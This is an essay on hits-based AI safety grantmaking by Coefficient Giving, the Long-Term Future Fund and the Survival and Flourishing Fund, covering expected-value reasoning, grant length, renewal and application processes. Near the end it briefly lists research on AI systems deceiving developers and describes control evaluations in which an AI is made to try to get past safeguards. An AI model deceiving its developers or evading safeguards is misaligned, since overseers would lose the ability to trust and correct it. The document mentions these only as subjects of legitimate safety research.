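# Hits-based philanthropy and tolerance for failure in AI safety grantmaking

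## The three funders and the idea of paying for likely failure

AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether because people misuse it or because it pursues aims its makers never intended. Some work at AI companies or universities. Many of the rest work in small nonprofits or alone, and rely on grants.

Three of the funders behind those grants are Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025; the Long-Term Future Fund, whose managers announced in the summer of 2026 that they were closing it; and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. All three have funded work that could easily fail, and Coefficient Giving does so as a matter of policy.

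### Expected value and hits

The doctrine goes by the name of hits-based giving. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, set it out in a 2016 post, in which he wrote that the organisation would even support work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value was high enough. To find the expected value of a grant, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Karnofsky compared two imaginary grants of $1 million. The first would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The second had a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000:

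- Safe grant: 1.0 × 500 = 500 deaths prevented
- Risky grant: (0.9 × 0) + (0.1 × 5,000) = 500 deaths prevented

On this measure the two are equally good, so expected value alone gives a funder no reason to seek out risk. Karnofsky argued for taking risks because he suspected that a few enormous successes account for a large share of all the good that philanthropy does. He supported this with cases from the history of philanthropy and a comparison with venture capital. Hits-based giving means acting on that suspicion by funding many projects that will probably fail, expecting a few large successes to account for most of the good done.

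The number of grants matters a great deal. A funder who makes one grant of the risky kind ends up with nothing nine times in ten. A funder who makes fifty can expect about five successes, and the chance that all fifty fail is 0.9 multiplied by itself fifty times, or about half of one per cent. (This assumes that the projects succeed or fail independently. Fifty researchers who share one mistaken premise can all fail together.)

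Funders do not know the probabilities for real grants. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the current statement of the policy, repeats the 2016 example but warns that staff suspect their estimates are too optimistic and that failed risky bets can have real downsides, so uncertainty can be a practical reason to choose the safer grant. A more basic problem in AI safety is that nobody can count the deaths a theorem has prevented. Coefficient Giving (2025) concedes that formal calculation is less illuminating when the ultimate goal is a small change in the probability of a catastrophe, and its staff then rely on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking. "Expected value" in this field is therefore mostly a way of organising a judgement, and the result depends heavily on who makes that judgement.

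### Coefficient Giving

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. They give through their foundation, Good Ventures, and have committed to spending the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes.

The organisation began in late 2011 as GiveWell Labs, a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell. According to the EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy* entry, it became the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014 and dropped the word "Project" around December 2019. It separated from GiveWell in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and took the name Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. For most of its history it had worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures" (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025), but by 2025 it was also advising many other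 donors, and people kept confusing it with better-known organisations. When it changed its name, it also turned its internal programmes into funds that outside donors can join.

Good Ventures is still the main source of the money Coefficient Giving directs. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed more than $1 billion in 2025, of which a little over $200 million came from other donors. AI is only one of its causes. It runs 14 funds, including ones for farm animal welfare and lead poisoning.

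Coefficient Giving's spending on technical AI safety, which concerns how AI systems themselves work and behave, rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The 2025 total was spread over more than 200 grants, averaging somewhat below $800,000. Grant sizes vary widely. In 2019 the organisation gave $250,000 to a student side project that later became MATS, a large training programme for safety researchers. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory that Coefficient Giving supports, runs on a $36 million grant. Coefficient Giving's newest scheme, *Project Tailwind*, calls for people to found new AI safety organisations. *Open Thread 451*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says the scheme offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation around it.

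Recipients range from established institutions to individual researchers with speculative ideas. Specialist staff investigate each opportunity and recommend grants. Senior leaders must approve each grant, but they often defer to the staff member who knows the field best.

### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund made much smaller grants. It belonged to EA Funds, a grantmaking project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. The fund relied on donations and specialised in small, early grants to individuals and new projects, which a large foundation would rarely take the time to evaluate. EA Funds reports that it made more than 820 grants after 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, or about $42,000 each. That might support one researcher for some months,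 or for a year if they live cheaply.

A small committee of fund managers chose the grants. One former manager recalled in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that in June 2020 the committee had five members and ran three rounds a year, each with about fifty applications and some $450,000 in grants. The fund relied largely on managers who spent most of their working time on research, policy or running organisations. The idea was that people who do the work can best judge others who propose to do it.

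Those managers have now decided to stop, and one of them explained why in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Few others made grants in AI safety when the fund began, but several funders now make many, and the managers had other work that they thought more valuable. There was also a legal problem, which is relevant to funding unlikely projects in general. Grants to individuals, to companies and to work close to politics took disproportionate time and created disproportionate risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism. These included many of the grants that most excited the manager, who admitted to gradually considering a narrower range of grants as a result.

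About $3.7 million remained. Roughly three quarters is to go to existing applicants and similar projects, much of it through *Lightcone Commons*, a new platform where donors use a shared set of evaluators. The rest helps start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, with a full-time head and grants typically below $150,000. EA Funds says the successor will offer funding that is "early-stage, fast, and tolerant of failure", and tells donors to expect little or no return from most of its grants.

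The managers who closed the old fund thought its record reflected the judgement of particular people, so they did not hand over its name. Outsiders have taken the same view. Giving What We Can announced in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it could not apply its evaluation of the old fund to the new one. The Transformative AI Fund plans to publish its first report at the end of 2026, so for now the record of small grants of this kind is the older fund's.

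### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds, mainly for Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. The fund recruits evaluators and recommends grants, and Tallinn provides the money. The totals have grown from about $2 million in the first round, at the end of 2019, to $34.33 million in 2025. Based on the figures in *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and the 2025 results, the totals in nine of twelve rounds exceeded the top of the fund's own estimate.

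The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists 88 grants, ranging from $15,950 to a little over $2 million, with a median of about $240,000. All are for general support, which means the money goes to an organisation or research programme and isn't tied to a listed project. The group can therefore abandon an idea that is going badly and take up another without asking permission.

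Charities and companies can apply directly. An individual needs a fiscal sponsor, a charity that agrees to receive the money and take legal responsibility for it. For example, the independent researcher John Wentworth was to receive $258,000 through the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure for his research.

In 2025, twelve evaluators, whom the fund calls Recommenders, each estimated numerically how much good further money would do at each applicant. Tallinn decided how much weight to give each Recommender. The fund calls this procedure the S-Process. The announcement explains the method but gives no forecast of how many grants will fail, so readers have to infer the fund's tolerance for failure from what it funds.

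The Survival and Flourishing Fund is still active and planned to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in 2026. Its main recommendations were due in September, and those of three smaller rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, were due by the end of November. Lightcone Commons now also uses the fund's S-Process, and the donors to its first round include both Tallinn and Moskovitz.

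### Slow research and the time to do it

Some safety research takes years to show results. One example is agent foundations, the attempt to define mathematically what it means for a system to have goals, hold beliefs and act on them. The textbook account of a rational agent places the agent outside the world it is deciding about, with a list of options and a complete model of where each one leads. But a real computer program is part of the world it has to model and much smaller than that world, and its predictions about its own choices can affect the facts it is trying to predict.

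Researchers in this area look for definitions that still work under those conditions, which they hope to use to prove things about real AI systems. A proof that a system will keep to its goal is of little use if the definition of "goal" doesn't fit any machine that someone could build. A researcher may spend two years on a promising definition and then find a simple case that breaks it. The researcher has learned something, and has perhaps spared others the same work, but may have nothing to publish. The Survival and Flourishing Fund pays for some work of this kind. Its 2025 list includes $165,000 and $79,000 for two programmes of the Agent Foundations Field Network, and $140,000 for the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory.

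A benchmark, by contrast, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to measure what AI systems can do. A small team can write a few hundred tasks, run the leading models on them and publish a table of scores within months. Other people can check the scores by rerunning the tasks. This doesn't make the benchmark less valuable than the theory, and it may well be more valuable. But if a benchmark is going badly, its makers and their funder will find out early. Nine months into a theoretical project, a researcher who is close to an important result may look much the same from outside as one who is lost.

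A grant that suits the benchmark may therefore not suit the theory, even if the two cost the same per month. One relevant quantity is the runway, which is the time a person or organisation can keep working on the money in hand. Another is the horizon, which is usually shorter and is the time a researcher can plan for before a funding decision depends on the results so far. Suppose a grant lasts twelve months and the next funder takes six months to decide. The runway at the start is twelve months, but a researcher who needs the new money before the old money runs out has to apply by month six. If the application will be judged on results, the horizon is six months. General support doesn't change these dates, but it gives the researcher more freedom over what to do in those six months.

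The donors' fortunes also limit how patient they can be. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both hold wealth that is heavily exposed to AI. If so, a crash in the value of AI companies could force many grantees to shorten their plans at once.

A funder's acceptance of failure may not lengthen the time a researcher can plan for. Portfolio tolerance is a funder's willingness to see many of its grants fail, whatever then happens to the grantees. Grantee tolerance is its willingness to keep supporting a researcher whose project has failed or has not yet shown results. The funder with fifty risky grants could refuse further money to all forty-five researchers whose projects failed and still follow Karnofsky's arithmetic.

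## What makes slow research worth attempting on a grant

### Ten projects and one winner

In the simplest mathematical model of hits-based giving, turning away those forty-five researchers would cost the funder nothing. A funder pays for n projects in one field, and only the best of them ends up mattering. The value of each project follows an exponential distribution with mean m, so about 63% of projects are worth less than m and a few are worth several times as much. If the projects are independent, the expected value of the best one is

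m × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n)

The best of n projects is like the longest-lasting of n light bulbs switched on together. Suppose the bulbs' lifetimes follow this distribution, with an average of m hours. Any of the n bulbs could fail first, and the first failure comes after m/n hours on average. Exponential bulbs don't wear out with age, so the rest are as good as new, and the next failure takes an average of another m/(n − 1) hours. Once only one bulb is left, it lasts a further m hours on average. The average lifetime of the longest-lasting bulb is the sum of these waits.

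The answer is about 2.9m for ten projects and about 4.5m for fifty. Each extra project adds something, but less than the one before (the tenth adds a tenth of m).

The researchers are in a different position from the funder. Each of the ten has a one in ten chance of running the best project, and the funder gets the same 2.9m whatever happens to the other nine afterwards. Suppose the funder has money for ten more projects a year later. Because the model treats every project as independent, researchers who failed last year are exactly as promising as strangers. The model therefore supports tolerating failed projects across a portfolio but gives the funder no reason to keep funding the people who ran them. In practice, a failure probably lowers a funder's opinion of a researcher at least a little, which makes the strangers look better.

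Slow projects fit the model even less well, because every project in it delivers its value at once. A funder who treats the lack of a result as a bad result will drop unfinished projects along with failed ones.

The model also assumes that researchers will keep proposing risky projects no matter how the funder treats those who fail. If they switch to safer projects, the funder loses the chance of the very large successes that justified the policy.

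### Why a researcher might play safe

In *Motivating Innovation*, the economist Manso (2011) worked out how an employer should pay a worker to try new methods. In each of his model's two periods, the worker can use a conventional method with a known chance of success, try a new method with an unknown chance, or shirk. The new method initially seems less likely to succeed than the conventional one, but a single success makes it seem more likely to. Manso defines exploring as trying the new method first, then keeping it if it works and returning to the conventional method if it doesn't.

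Some invented numbers show why this can be worthwhile. Let the conventional method succeed half the time, and let each success be worth 1. Using it twice is worth 1 on average. Let p be the new method's initial chance of success, and suppose that one success would raise the estimate to 80%. Exploring is then worth:

- p from the first period
- 0.8p from carrying on in the cases where the new method worked
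- 0.5(1 − p) from going back in the cases where it didn't

The total is 0.5 + 1.3p, which exceeds 1 when p is above about 0.38. So the new method is worth trying even when it is quite a bit more likely to fail than the old one, because trying it produces information. If the worker has more periods in which to use that information, or a team to share it with, an even lower chance of success is enough.

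In the model, the employer sees results but not which method produced them. A bonus for early success is therefore a mistake, because the conventional method is more likely to produce early success. The cheapest contract that gets the worker to explore pays nothing for early success and withholds the reward until the end. A worker who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who does the reverse. When the new method is very likely to fail at first, the employer may even do best to pay more for two failures than for an early success that doesn't last, because two failures are better evidence that the worker tried something new. In a laboratory experiment by Manso and a colleague, people innovated more when their pay allowed for early failure and rewarded later success.

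Manso calls the overall effect of threatened dismissal on exploration "ambiguous". The threat pushes people towards the conventional method, because that is how they avoid failing, but it also stops them from shirking. For a funder, an early cut-off may help if the main worry is that a theorist will do very little for two years. If the theorist would work hard either way and is choosing between a hard problem and a quick benchmark, the same cut-off favours the benchmark.

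His result on commitment is clearer. A series of short contracts works as well as a long one for routine work, but it always does worse for exploration, and in some cases it can't get the worker to explore at all. Under short contracts, the employer can only reward what happened in the current period, which favours the conventional method. But exploration also requires feedback, because the worker has to know when to give up on the new method. A review halfway through a project can therefore be useful, as long as the researcher doesn't lose the grant for having little to show.

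The employer in Manso's model can pay bonuses, but a typical research grant pays the same whether the project works or not, so the funder rewards or punishes researchers mainly through decisions about renewal. Venture capital, which Karnofsky compares to hits-based giving, is closer to Manso's contract. Founders earn little from early success and a great deal if they eventually sell the company or list it on the stock market, whereas a safety researcher who solves an important problem after three years has no shares to sell. The partners who manage a venture fund take a share of the profits, which gives them a reason to keep projects going longer than is efficient. By Manso's reasoning, this may encourage exploration.

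Announcing a tolerance for failure may not change behavior much. Manso retells how Bank of America turned 25 branches into laboratories for new services and told the team in charge to aim for a 30% failure rate. In the first year, only 10% of the experiments failed. The team's leader explained that they were still trying to win over the rest of the bank: "If we have too many failures, we just won't be accepted." The executives considered raising the target to 40%.

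### Three years and two reviews

An invented example shows how much the choice between safe and slow research depends on grant renewal. A researcher has three years and two possible plans. The safe plan is a series of one-year projects, each with an 80% chance of success and worth 1 if it succeeds. The slow plan is a single three-year project with a 10% chance of being worth 50 and a 90% chance of being worth nothing.

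The funder reviews the work after year one and after year two. A researcher with a visible result wins renewal with probability 0.9, and a researcher without one wins it with probability q. On the safe plan, a researcher has a visible result whenever that year's project succeeds. On the slow plan, a researcher has one at only 15% of reviews.

If there were no reviews, the slow plan would be worth 0.1 × 50 = 5 and the safe plan 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. Now add the reviews, with q at 0.3:

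- Slow plan: the chance of passing one review is (0.15 × 0.9) + (0.85 × 0.3) = 0.39. The chance of passing both is 0.39², or about 0.15, and the plan is worth 0.39² × 5 ≈ 0.76.
- Safe plan: the chance of passing one review is (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.3) = 0.78, and the plan is worth 0.8 × (1 + 0.78 + 0.78²) ≈ 1.91.

| Chance of renewal with nothing to show (q) | Chance that the slow plan reaches year three | Value of slow plan | Value of safe plan |
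|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15% | 0.76 | 1.91 |
| 0.59 | 41% | about 2.03 | about 2.03 |
| 0.8 | 66% | 3.32 | 2.12 |
| No reviews | 100% | 5 | 2.4 |

The number q measures grantee tolerance. When q is below about 0.59, the researcher should choose the safe plan, even though the slow one is worth twice as much if the funder doesn't stop it. The researcher in the example cares only about how much good the work does, and a project that the funder will probably stop does very little. A researcher who also wants to stay employed has another reason to choose the safe plan. Even at q = 0.8, it offers a 77% chance of three years' funding, compared with 66% for the slow plan.

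A funder can be equally tolerant of failure across its portfolio with or without reviews. Suppose ten researchers all take the slow plan. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is about 65% without reviews and about 14% with two reviews and q at 0.3. In either case, the funder can truthfully say that it expects most of its grants to fail.

Stopping a project early saves money for somebody else, but not enough to make the slow plan better than the safe one. At q = 0.3, the slow plan uses about 1.54 years of funding on average and produces 0.49 per funded year, compared with 0.8 for the safe plan. If the funder lets the slow plan run for three years, it produces 1.67 a year.

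These figures depend on some strong assumptions. The yearly results of the safe plan are independent of one another, and so are the outcomes of the two reviews. No other funder steps in after a refusal, and two thirds of a proof is worth nothing. The most important assumption is that whether a project has something to show at a review is independent of whether it eventually succeeds. The funder therefore learns nothing from the reviews about which slow projects to keep, and is as likely to refuse a project that would have succeeded as one that would have failed.

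Better information can make the slow plan worth more than the safe one. Suppose slow projects that will succeed have something to show 60% of the time, and the others only 10% of the time, so that the average is still 15%. At q = 0.3, a future success now passes each review with probability 0.66, and the slow plan is worth about 2.18, which is more than the safe plan. A strict funder can therefore do well if its reviewers can recognise real progress in unfinished work, but reviewers who can only count papers have to be much more lenient.

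Fewer reviews would also help. If the funder drops the review after year one and keeps the other, the break-even value of q falls from 0.59 to about 0.37. (Many grants to individual safety researchers last a year or less, so a three-year project may face more than two such decisions.)

### Hits and flops in biomedical research

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) is the best-known test of these ideas on working scientists. It compared biomedical investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private American charity, with similarly accomplished scientists who relied on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder. Howard Hughes funded people rather than projects, for about five years at a time, let them change direction and tolerated early failure. The NIH had shorter review cycles and wanted more concrete proposals. Azoulay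 told MIT News that "the researcher has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished."

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute chose scientists it expected to do well, so a simple comparison with NIH-funded scientists would mix the effect of its funding with the effect of their talent. Azoulay and colleagues therefore weighted the NIH group so that its earlier record resembled the Hughes group's, and looked at how each group's output changed after the appointments.

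Howard Hughes investigators published about 39% more papers than they otherwise would have, and about 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations, based on a comparison with NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers. They also had about 35% more flops, meaning papers that were cited less, after adjusting for age, than their least-cited work from before the appointment.

The rise in flops is important because talent alone would not obviously produce it. If Howard Hughes had simply spotted rising stars, their weak papers might have become rarer. But it is easy to read too much into the rise, because total output grew by about the same proportion, leaving flops at roughly the same share of papers as before. The share of papers at the very top grew by around 40%. These results fit scientists who took more risks and also got more done, and it is hard to separate the effects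 of risk-taking from those of higher output.

We also can't tell from the study which part of the arrangement produced the effect. Howard Hughes grants were larger as well as longer and less restrictive, and the appointment brings prestige, which may attract good students and citations. A critique on the blog Nintil suggests that the effect may be too large to be true, and notes Azoulay's own doubts about whether the model would work on a larger scale. The programme served a narrow elite who had all already shown they could produce excellent research. Leaving such people alone is much less risky for a funder than leaving a newcomer alone.

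### Longer grants with and without tenure

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, ran an experiment within a survey of American professors to isolate the effect of grant length. Each of 4,175 professors imagined receiving a grant for any research they liked, with a randomly chosen size ($100,000 to $2 million) and length (two to ten years). They then picked the two most important changes the grant would let them make from a list of five, which included taking on riskier projects and working faster. Because the grants were assigned at random, differences in talent can't explain any differences in answers between grants.

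Doubling the length of a grant lowered the share of the professors who chose to work faster by about 4 percentage points. But it had no clear effect on risk across the whole sample. The estimated increase was less than 1 point, too small to tell apart from zero.

That average combines different responses from professors with tenure, a permanent post from which a university can rarely dismiss them, and professors without it. Myers and Tham found that doubling the length of a grant raised the share of tenured professors choosing riskier projects by about 3 percentage points and lowered the share among untenured professors by between 3 and 4 points. The evidence for that fall is weaker than the evidence for the gap between the groups, so it is safer to conclude only that longer grants did not make untenured professors more willing to take risks. Professors outside the tenure system were the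 least inclined to respond to a longer grant by taking more risk.

Myers and Tham suggest that the length of one grant doesn't matter to untenured professors because they face other evaluations too soon. Assistant professors in the survey were on average about two and a half years from a tenure decision, and contracts for professors off the tenure track lasted about as long. With a seven-year grant instead of a four-year one, these researchers would still have to impress whoever decides on their tenure or next contract in year two or three.

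Even for tenured professors, the effects were modest. Myers and Tham estimated that a realistic reform, based on an NIH scheme that made grants about 30% longer and 15% smaller, would change the probability of choosing any of the five strategies by about 1 percentage point. On average, the professors would give up only about $57,000 from a grant of roughly $780,000 to have it for another year.

There are good reasons for caution about these findings. Only 3.3% of the professors Myers and Tham emailed completed the survey. Respondents had similar funding and publications to the rest, and a statistical correction for non-response made little difference, but it can't rule out every bias. The professors were also describing what they would do with hypothetical money, with no consequences if they were wrong, and it is easier to say one would take more risks than to spend three years on a problem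 that may have no solution.

Myers and Tham think the design of a grant probably has more effect on who applies than on how the winners behave. Long grants may attract people who already want to do slow work and would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Their experiment could not measure this, since every respondent received a grant without applying. In a field that depends on a few unusual researchers, attracting such people might well be a larger benefit than changing how the winners behave.

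### Safety researchers who live on grants

Neither study looked at AI safety researchers, so applying the findings to them is an inference. Many of them, like the professors off the tenure track in the survey, have no tenure and no prospect of it. The survey therefore gives some reason to doubt that a two-year grant will make them bolder than a one-year grant would. They will still need another grant or a job when it ends, and whoever decides may want to see papers.

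Professors in the survey, however, earned about $157,000 a year on average, of which only about $25,000 came from grants, and the hypothetical grant did not change their job security. For an independent safety researcher, the grant may be the whole salary, and a longer one provides some of the security that tenure gives a professor. Grant length could therefore matter more to such a researcher than to an assistant professor, but we can't estimate how much more from the survey.

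The evidence from professors also doesn't settle how independent researchers would trade money against time. Professors who found it hard to raise money valued an extra year at about $72,000, compared with $47,000 for those who raised it easily, and a researcher with only a few possible funders is more like the first group. But professors who drew more of their salary from grants cared more about the money, and independent researchers draw their whole salary from grants.

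The Howard Hughes results suggest that tolerating failure can work for grantees with a strong record, but they offer less guidance on someone who finished a training programme last year. A funder knows little about how such a person works without supervision, so Manso's point about shirking has some force. Automatic renewal for everybody would be expensive. The three-year example suggests a cheaper approach, sending unfinished work to someone who understands it well enough to tell a promising dead end from aimlessness. In a subject like agent foundations, only a handful of people may be able to do this, and some of them will be friends or rivals of the applicant.

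Before choosing a slow project, researchers also have to believe that the funder will be patient. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute had a long record that scientists could inspect. A new fund has none, and even well-meaning managers can't promise that their fund will still exist in three years, as the closure of the Long-Term Future Fund shows. Such a fund can make its promise credible by committing all the money for a three-year grant at the start, but then it can't stop paying if the project makes no progress.

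## How Coefficient Giving selects grants it expects may fail

### Karnofsky's argument in 2016

In his 2016 post, Karnofsky wrote that he suspected much of the best philanthropy is likely to fail. He gave three reasons why a funder trying to maximise expected value would often choose risky grants.

One reason Coefficient Giving accepts grants that may fail is that, judging by the history of philanthropy, a single success could make up for many failures. The Rockefeller Foundation funded research on crop yields that led to the Green Revolution, which by some estimates saved over a billion people from starvation. The philanthropist Katharine McCormick funded the early research behind the contraceptive pill. Conservative donors in the United States spent heavily on a legal movement whose success was hard to predict.

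Karnofsky also thought that philanthropists were well placed to take risks. Governments and investors have more money, but governments have to justify their spending to the public and investors need a profit. A philanthropist can pay for an idea that is unpopular, hard to explain or decades away from being useful. Finally, he pointed to venture capital, where a few investments produce most of the returns.

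The historical cases are probably the weakest part of the argument. They are well known because they succeeded, and we can't tell how often such bets succeed without counting the donors who took similar risks and achieved nothing. (Karnofsky claimed only that there were at least a few successes.) The point about other funders is stronger because it doesn't depend on a success rate. If governments and investors avoid some projects for reasons unrelated to their merit, some good ones will still need funding.

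Karnofsky concluded that Open Philanthropy should give up several rules that sound sensible. It would not insist on strong evidence, look for a high probability of success or defer to experts, though he would worry if no expert at all agreed with a grant. He also did not expect staff to justify every grant fully in writing. He feared that investigators who were already thinking about the public explanation would avoid ideas that were hard to summarise, so other staff wrote the public version after the main decision. He was even reluctant to put very high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest, because some of the people whose advice he most valued were his friends and housemates, and Open Philanthropy might have missed some of its best grants by excluding them.

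Instead of these rules, he relied on the judgement of a few people. In his view, staff should understand a field deeply or work closely with someone who does. Few people should make each decision, because a compromise between many is likely to be reasonable but unlikely to be extraordinary. Where possible, the funder should support strong leaders with few or no conditions, rather than find people to carry out its own plans.

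Almost all of this advice is about choosing grants. Only the advice about conditions attached to grants affects how the funder treats grantees afterwards. It gives them freedom while the money lasts but doesn't cover whether they can expect more. Karnofsky wanted to back many failures for each success, which is portfolio tolerance, but he didn't say what should happen to the people who ran the failed projects.

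### The policy today

The current policy statement keeps Karnofsky's three reasons but cites the polio vaccine instead of the conservative legal movement. It adds that an idea with strong evidence and obvious appeal probably already has enough funding. Its forecast is milder than Karnofsky's. Coefficient Giving expects some grants to achieve nothing, many to do about as well as predicted, and a few to do a disproportionate share of the good.

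Coefficient Giving also sets a condition that was not in the 2016 post. It tries to fund only grantees with "clear goals and legible outputs", and turns down a project if staff aren't sure what success would look like. This is a reasonable protection against vague proposals, but it could be a problem for a theorist looking for a definition of agency, who may be able to say little more about a successful definition than that it won't fail as earlier ones did.

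Coefficient Giving now also puts more emphasis on track records, because it believes past performance predicts future results. One of its examples is the biochemist David Baker, whom it first funded in 2017. The grant was a gamble on his plan to use machine learning to design proteins, but he was already a leader in his field, which made him a safer choice than a newcomer with an equally unusual plan. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

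The listed principles no longer include the advice to attach few conditions to grants. Instead, Coefficient Giving says it sometimes makes multi-year grants or offers promising grantees more than they asked for. In another of its examples, it was the first major funder of a campaign to allow more housing in American cities, and it increased its support when the early activists proved unexpectedly influential. The first grant was risky, but the increase followed visible success, so we can infer little from this example about how Coefficient Giving would have treated activists who had a good plan but had achieved nothing by then.

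### The minimum return

A funder that accepts a 90% chance of failure still has to decide which risky grants are worth making. Coefficient Giving does this mainly by setting a minimum expected return, or "bar". Its *Cost-Effectiveness* defines one unit of value as the benefit of giving one dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A dollar given to someone who earns $500 a year is worth about 100 units, and a year of healthy life is worth about 100,000. The bar is roughly 2,000 units per dollar spent, or one year of healthy life for every $50.

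Coefficient Giving says that a near-certain return of 3,000 units per dollar would pass, and so would a 10% chance of 30,000. For a grant of $1 million, the risky case works out like this:

- Success (10%): 30 billion units, equal to 300,000 years of healthy life
- Failure (90%): nothing
- Expected value: 0.1 × 30 billion = 3 billion units, or 3,000 per dollar

The risky grant would still pass with about a 6.7% chance of success, because 0.067 × 30,000 is roughly 2,000. At 5%, it would be worth 1,500 units per dollar and would fall short. The decision therefore depends on whether staff can tell a 10% chance from a 5% chance, which is very hard for a project unlike anything they have funded before. Halving the safe grant's value would make it fall short too, but staff are less likely to be that wrong about something close to certain.

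Coefficient Giving's example of an ordinary case is a cheap scanner that detects lead in paint. The project succeeds only if regulators confirm that the scanner is accurate, use it in countries with a serious lead problem, and then reduce the lead in paint. Staff estimate the probability of each step and multiply these probabilities. They expect a $350,000 grant to prevent 0.16% of the world's harm from lead, or about 23,000 years of healthy life. The return is about 6,500 units per dollar, more than three times its bar for funding.

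This account mostly describes global health, where Coefficient Giving considers its methods most developed. Coefficient Giving says similar principles guide its other work, but the account gives no figure for an AI safety grant. Such a figure would be of limited use because it would depend on differences in risk that nobody can measure. As a rough calculation, suppose a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, who would otherwise have an average of 30 healthy years left. Preventing it would be worth 2.4 × 10¹⁶ units, so a $1 million grant would reach the bar if it made the catastrophe less likely by about one in 12 million. If a theorem reduces the risk by one in a million, the grant achieves 12 times what the bar requires, but if the reduction is one in a billion, it falls short by a factor of more than 80.

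In AI safety, the bar therefore probably works more as a reminder to compare each proposal with other uses of the money. Coefficient Giving writes that it has tried to equalise the value of the last dollar spent within causes, but only "sometimes" across them. It now wants to focus more on ambitious goals and less on small differences between grants.

### From a 300-word note to a payment

Coefficient Giving finds most of its grantees itself, but it also runs open calls. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) invited proposals for technical AI safety research until 15 April 2025. A researcher who planned to estimate how often AI systems misbehave in very rare situations, for example, would first send a 300-word expression of interest. Staff expected to reply within two weeks, and invited promising applicants to send a research plan, a timeline and a budget.

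The main judge at this stage is the grant investigator, usually a specialist in the field. Jake Mendel, a programme officer on the technical team, was previously a research scientist at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which describes a training placement with the team, the work includes processing proposals, interviewing outside experts and persuading researchers to take up neglected problems. Trainees may also write a section of a future call for proposals, with guidance from a mentor.

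For a small grant, the written proposal and a short video call would probably be enough. For a larger one, the investigator would want to discuss the biggest doubts about the project. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes the usual process, in which an investigation takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. The investigator often starts by writing a short note for senior colleagues, but can skip this for proposals from an open call.

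If the case still looks good, the investigator writes a fuller internal document arguing for the grant. The internal staff guidance published in *Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant* (Levine 2019) has headings on the grantee's leadership, the grant's size, duration and cost-effectiveness, any reservations, and predictions about outcomes. Investigators now forecast the odds of success and track how accurate their forecasts are. They also consider the best and worst plausible cases, since a misguided project can do real damage.

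The document goes to the investigator's manager and to senior leaders, who usually decide within a week or two. In 2016, both Cari Tuna and Karnofsky had to approve every recommendation. Coefficient Giving has since changed its approval process again, to let the technical team work faster on the 2025 call. Some senior staff can also recommend small "discretionary" grants without the standard approval. Under Open Philanthropy's earlier rules, these could make up as much as 10% of a programme officer's grantmaking. Coefficient Giving once took a grant from proposal to approval in three days.

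Finally, Good Ventures or another funding partner does its own legal checks and pays the money. More than 99.5% of the grants conditionally approved by Coefficient Giving's leaders have eventually been funded, so this step rarely stops a grant. The median wait for payment in 2024 was 22 days for an individual and 76 days for a university outside the United States. An individual who took six weeks to write the full proposal might receive the money about four and a half months after sending the initial 300-word submission.

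This process helps unusual ideas that one investigator loves, because nobody has to persuade a whole committee. But an idea that no investigator finds promising is unlikely to reach the leaders. Investigators are also in short supply, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams.

The organisation also handles conflicts of interest more formally than Karnofsky's post might suggest. Investigators must make sure their approvers know of any conflict. Coefficient Giving may then bring in an independent reviewer or take the investigator off the grant, depending on how serious the conflict is and whether anyone else is qualified to judge the grant.

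### Favourite topics and harder ones

The 2025 call had a planned budget of $40 million over five months, with more available if the applications were good enough. It offered grants of $50,000 to $5 million for anything from computing costs to a new research organisation, and listed 21 research areas. Staff marked eight as favourites and warned that applications in three others would face a high bar.

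| Group of research areas | Areas | Favourites | High bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking and defending AI systems in tests | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour, such as deceiving developers | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Making models easier to understand | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Principled ways to predict behaviour | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Most of the favourites can be studied with experiments on existing language models. In a control evaluation, for example, one team sets up safeguards around an AI system and another makes the system try to get past them. Researchers can report the result whether or not the safeguards hold.

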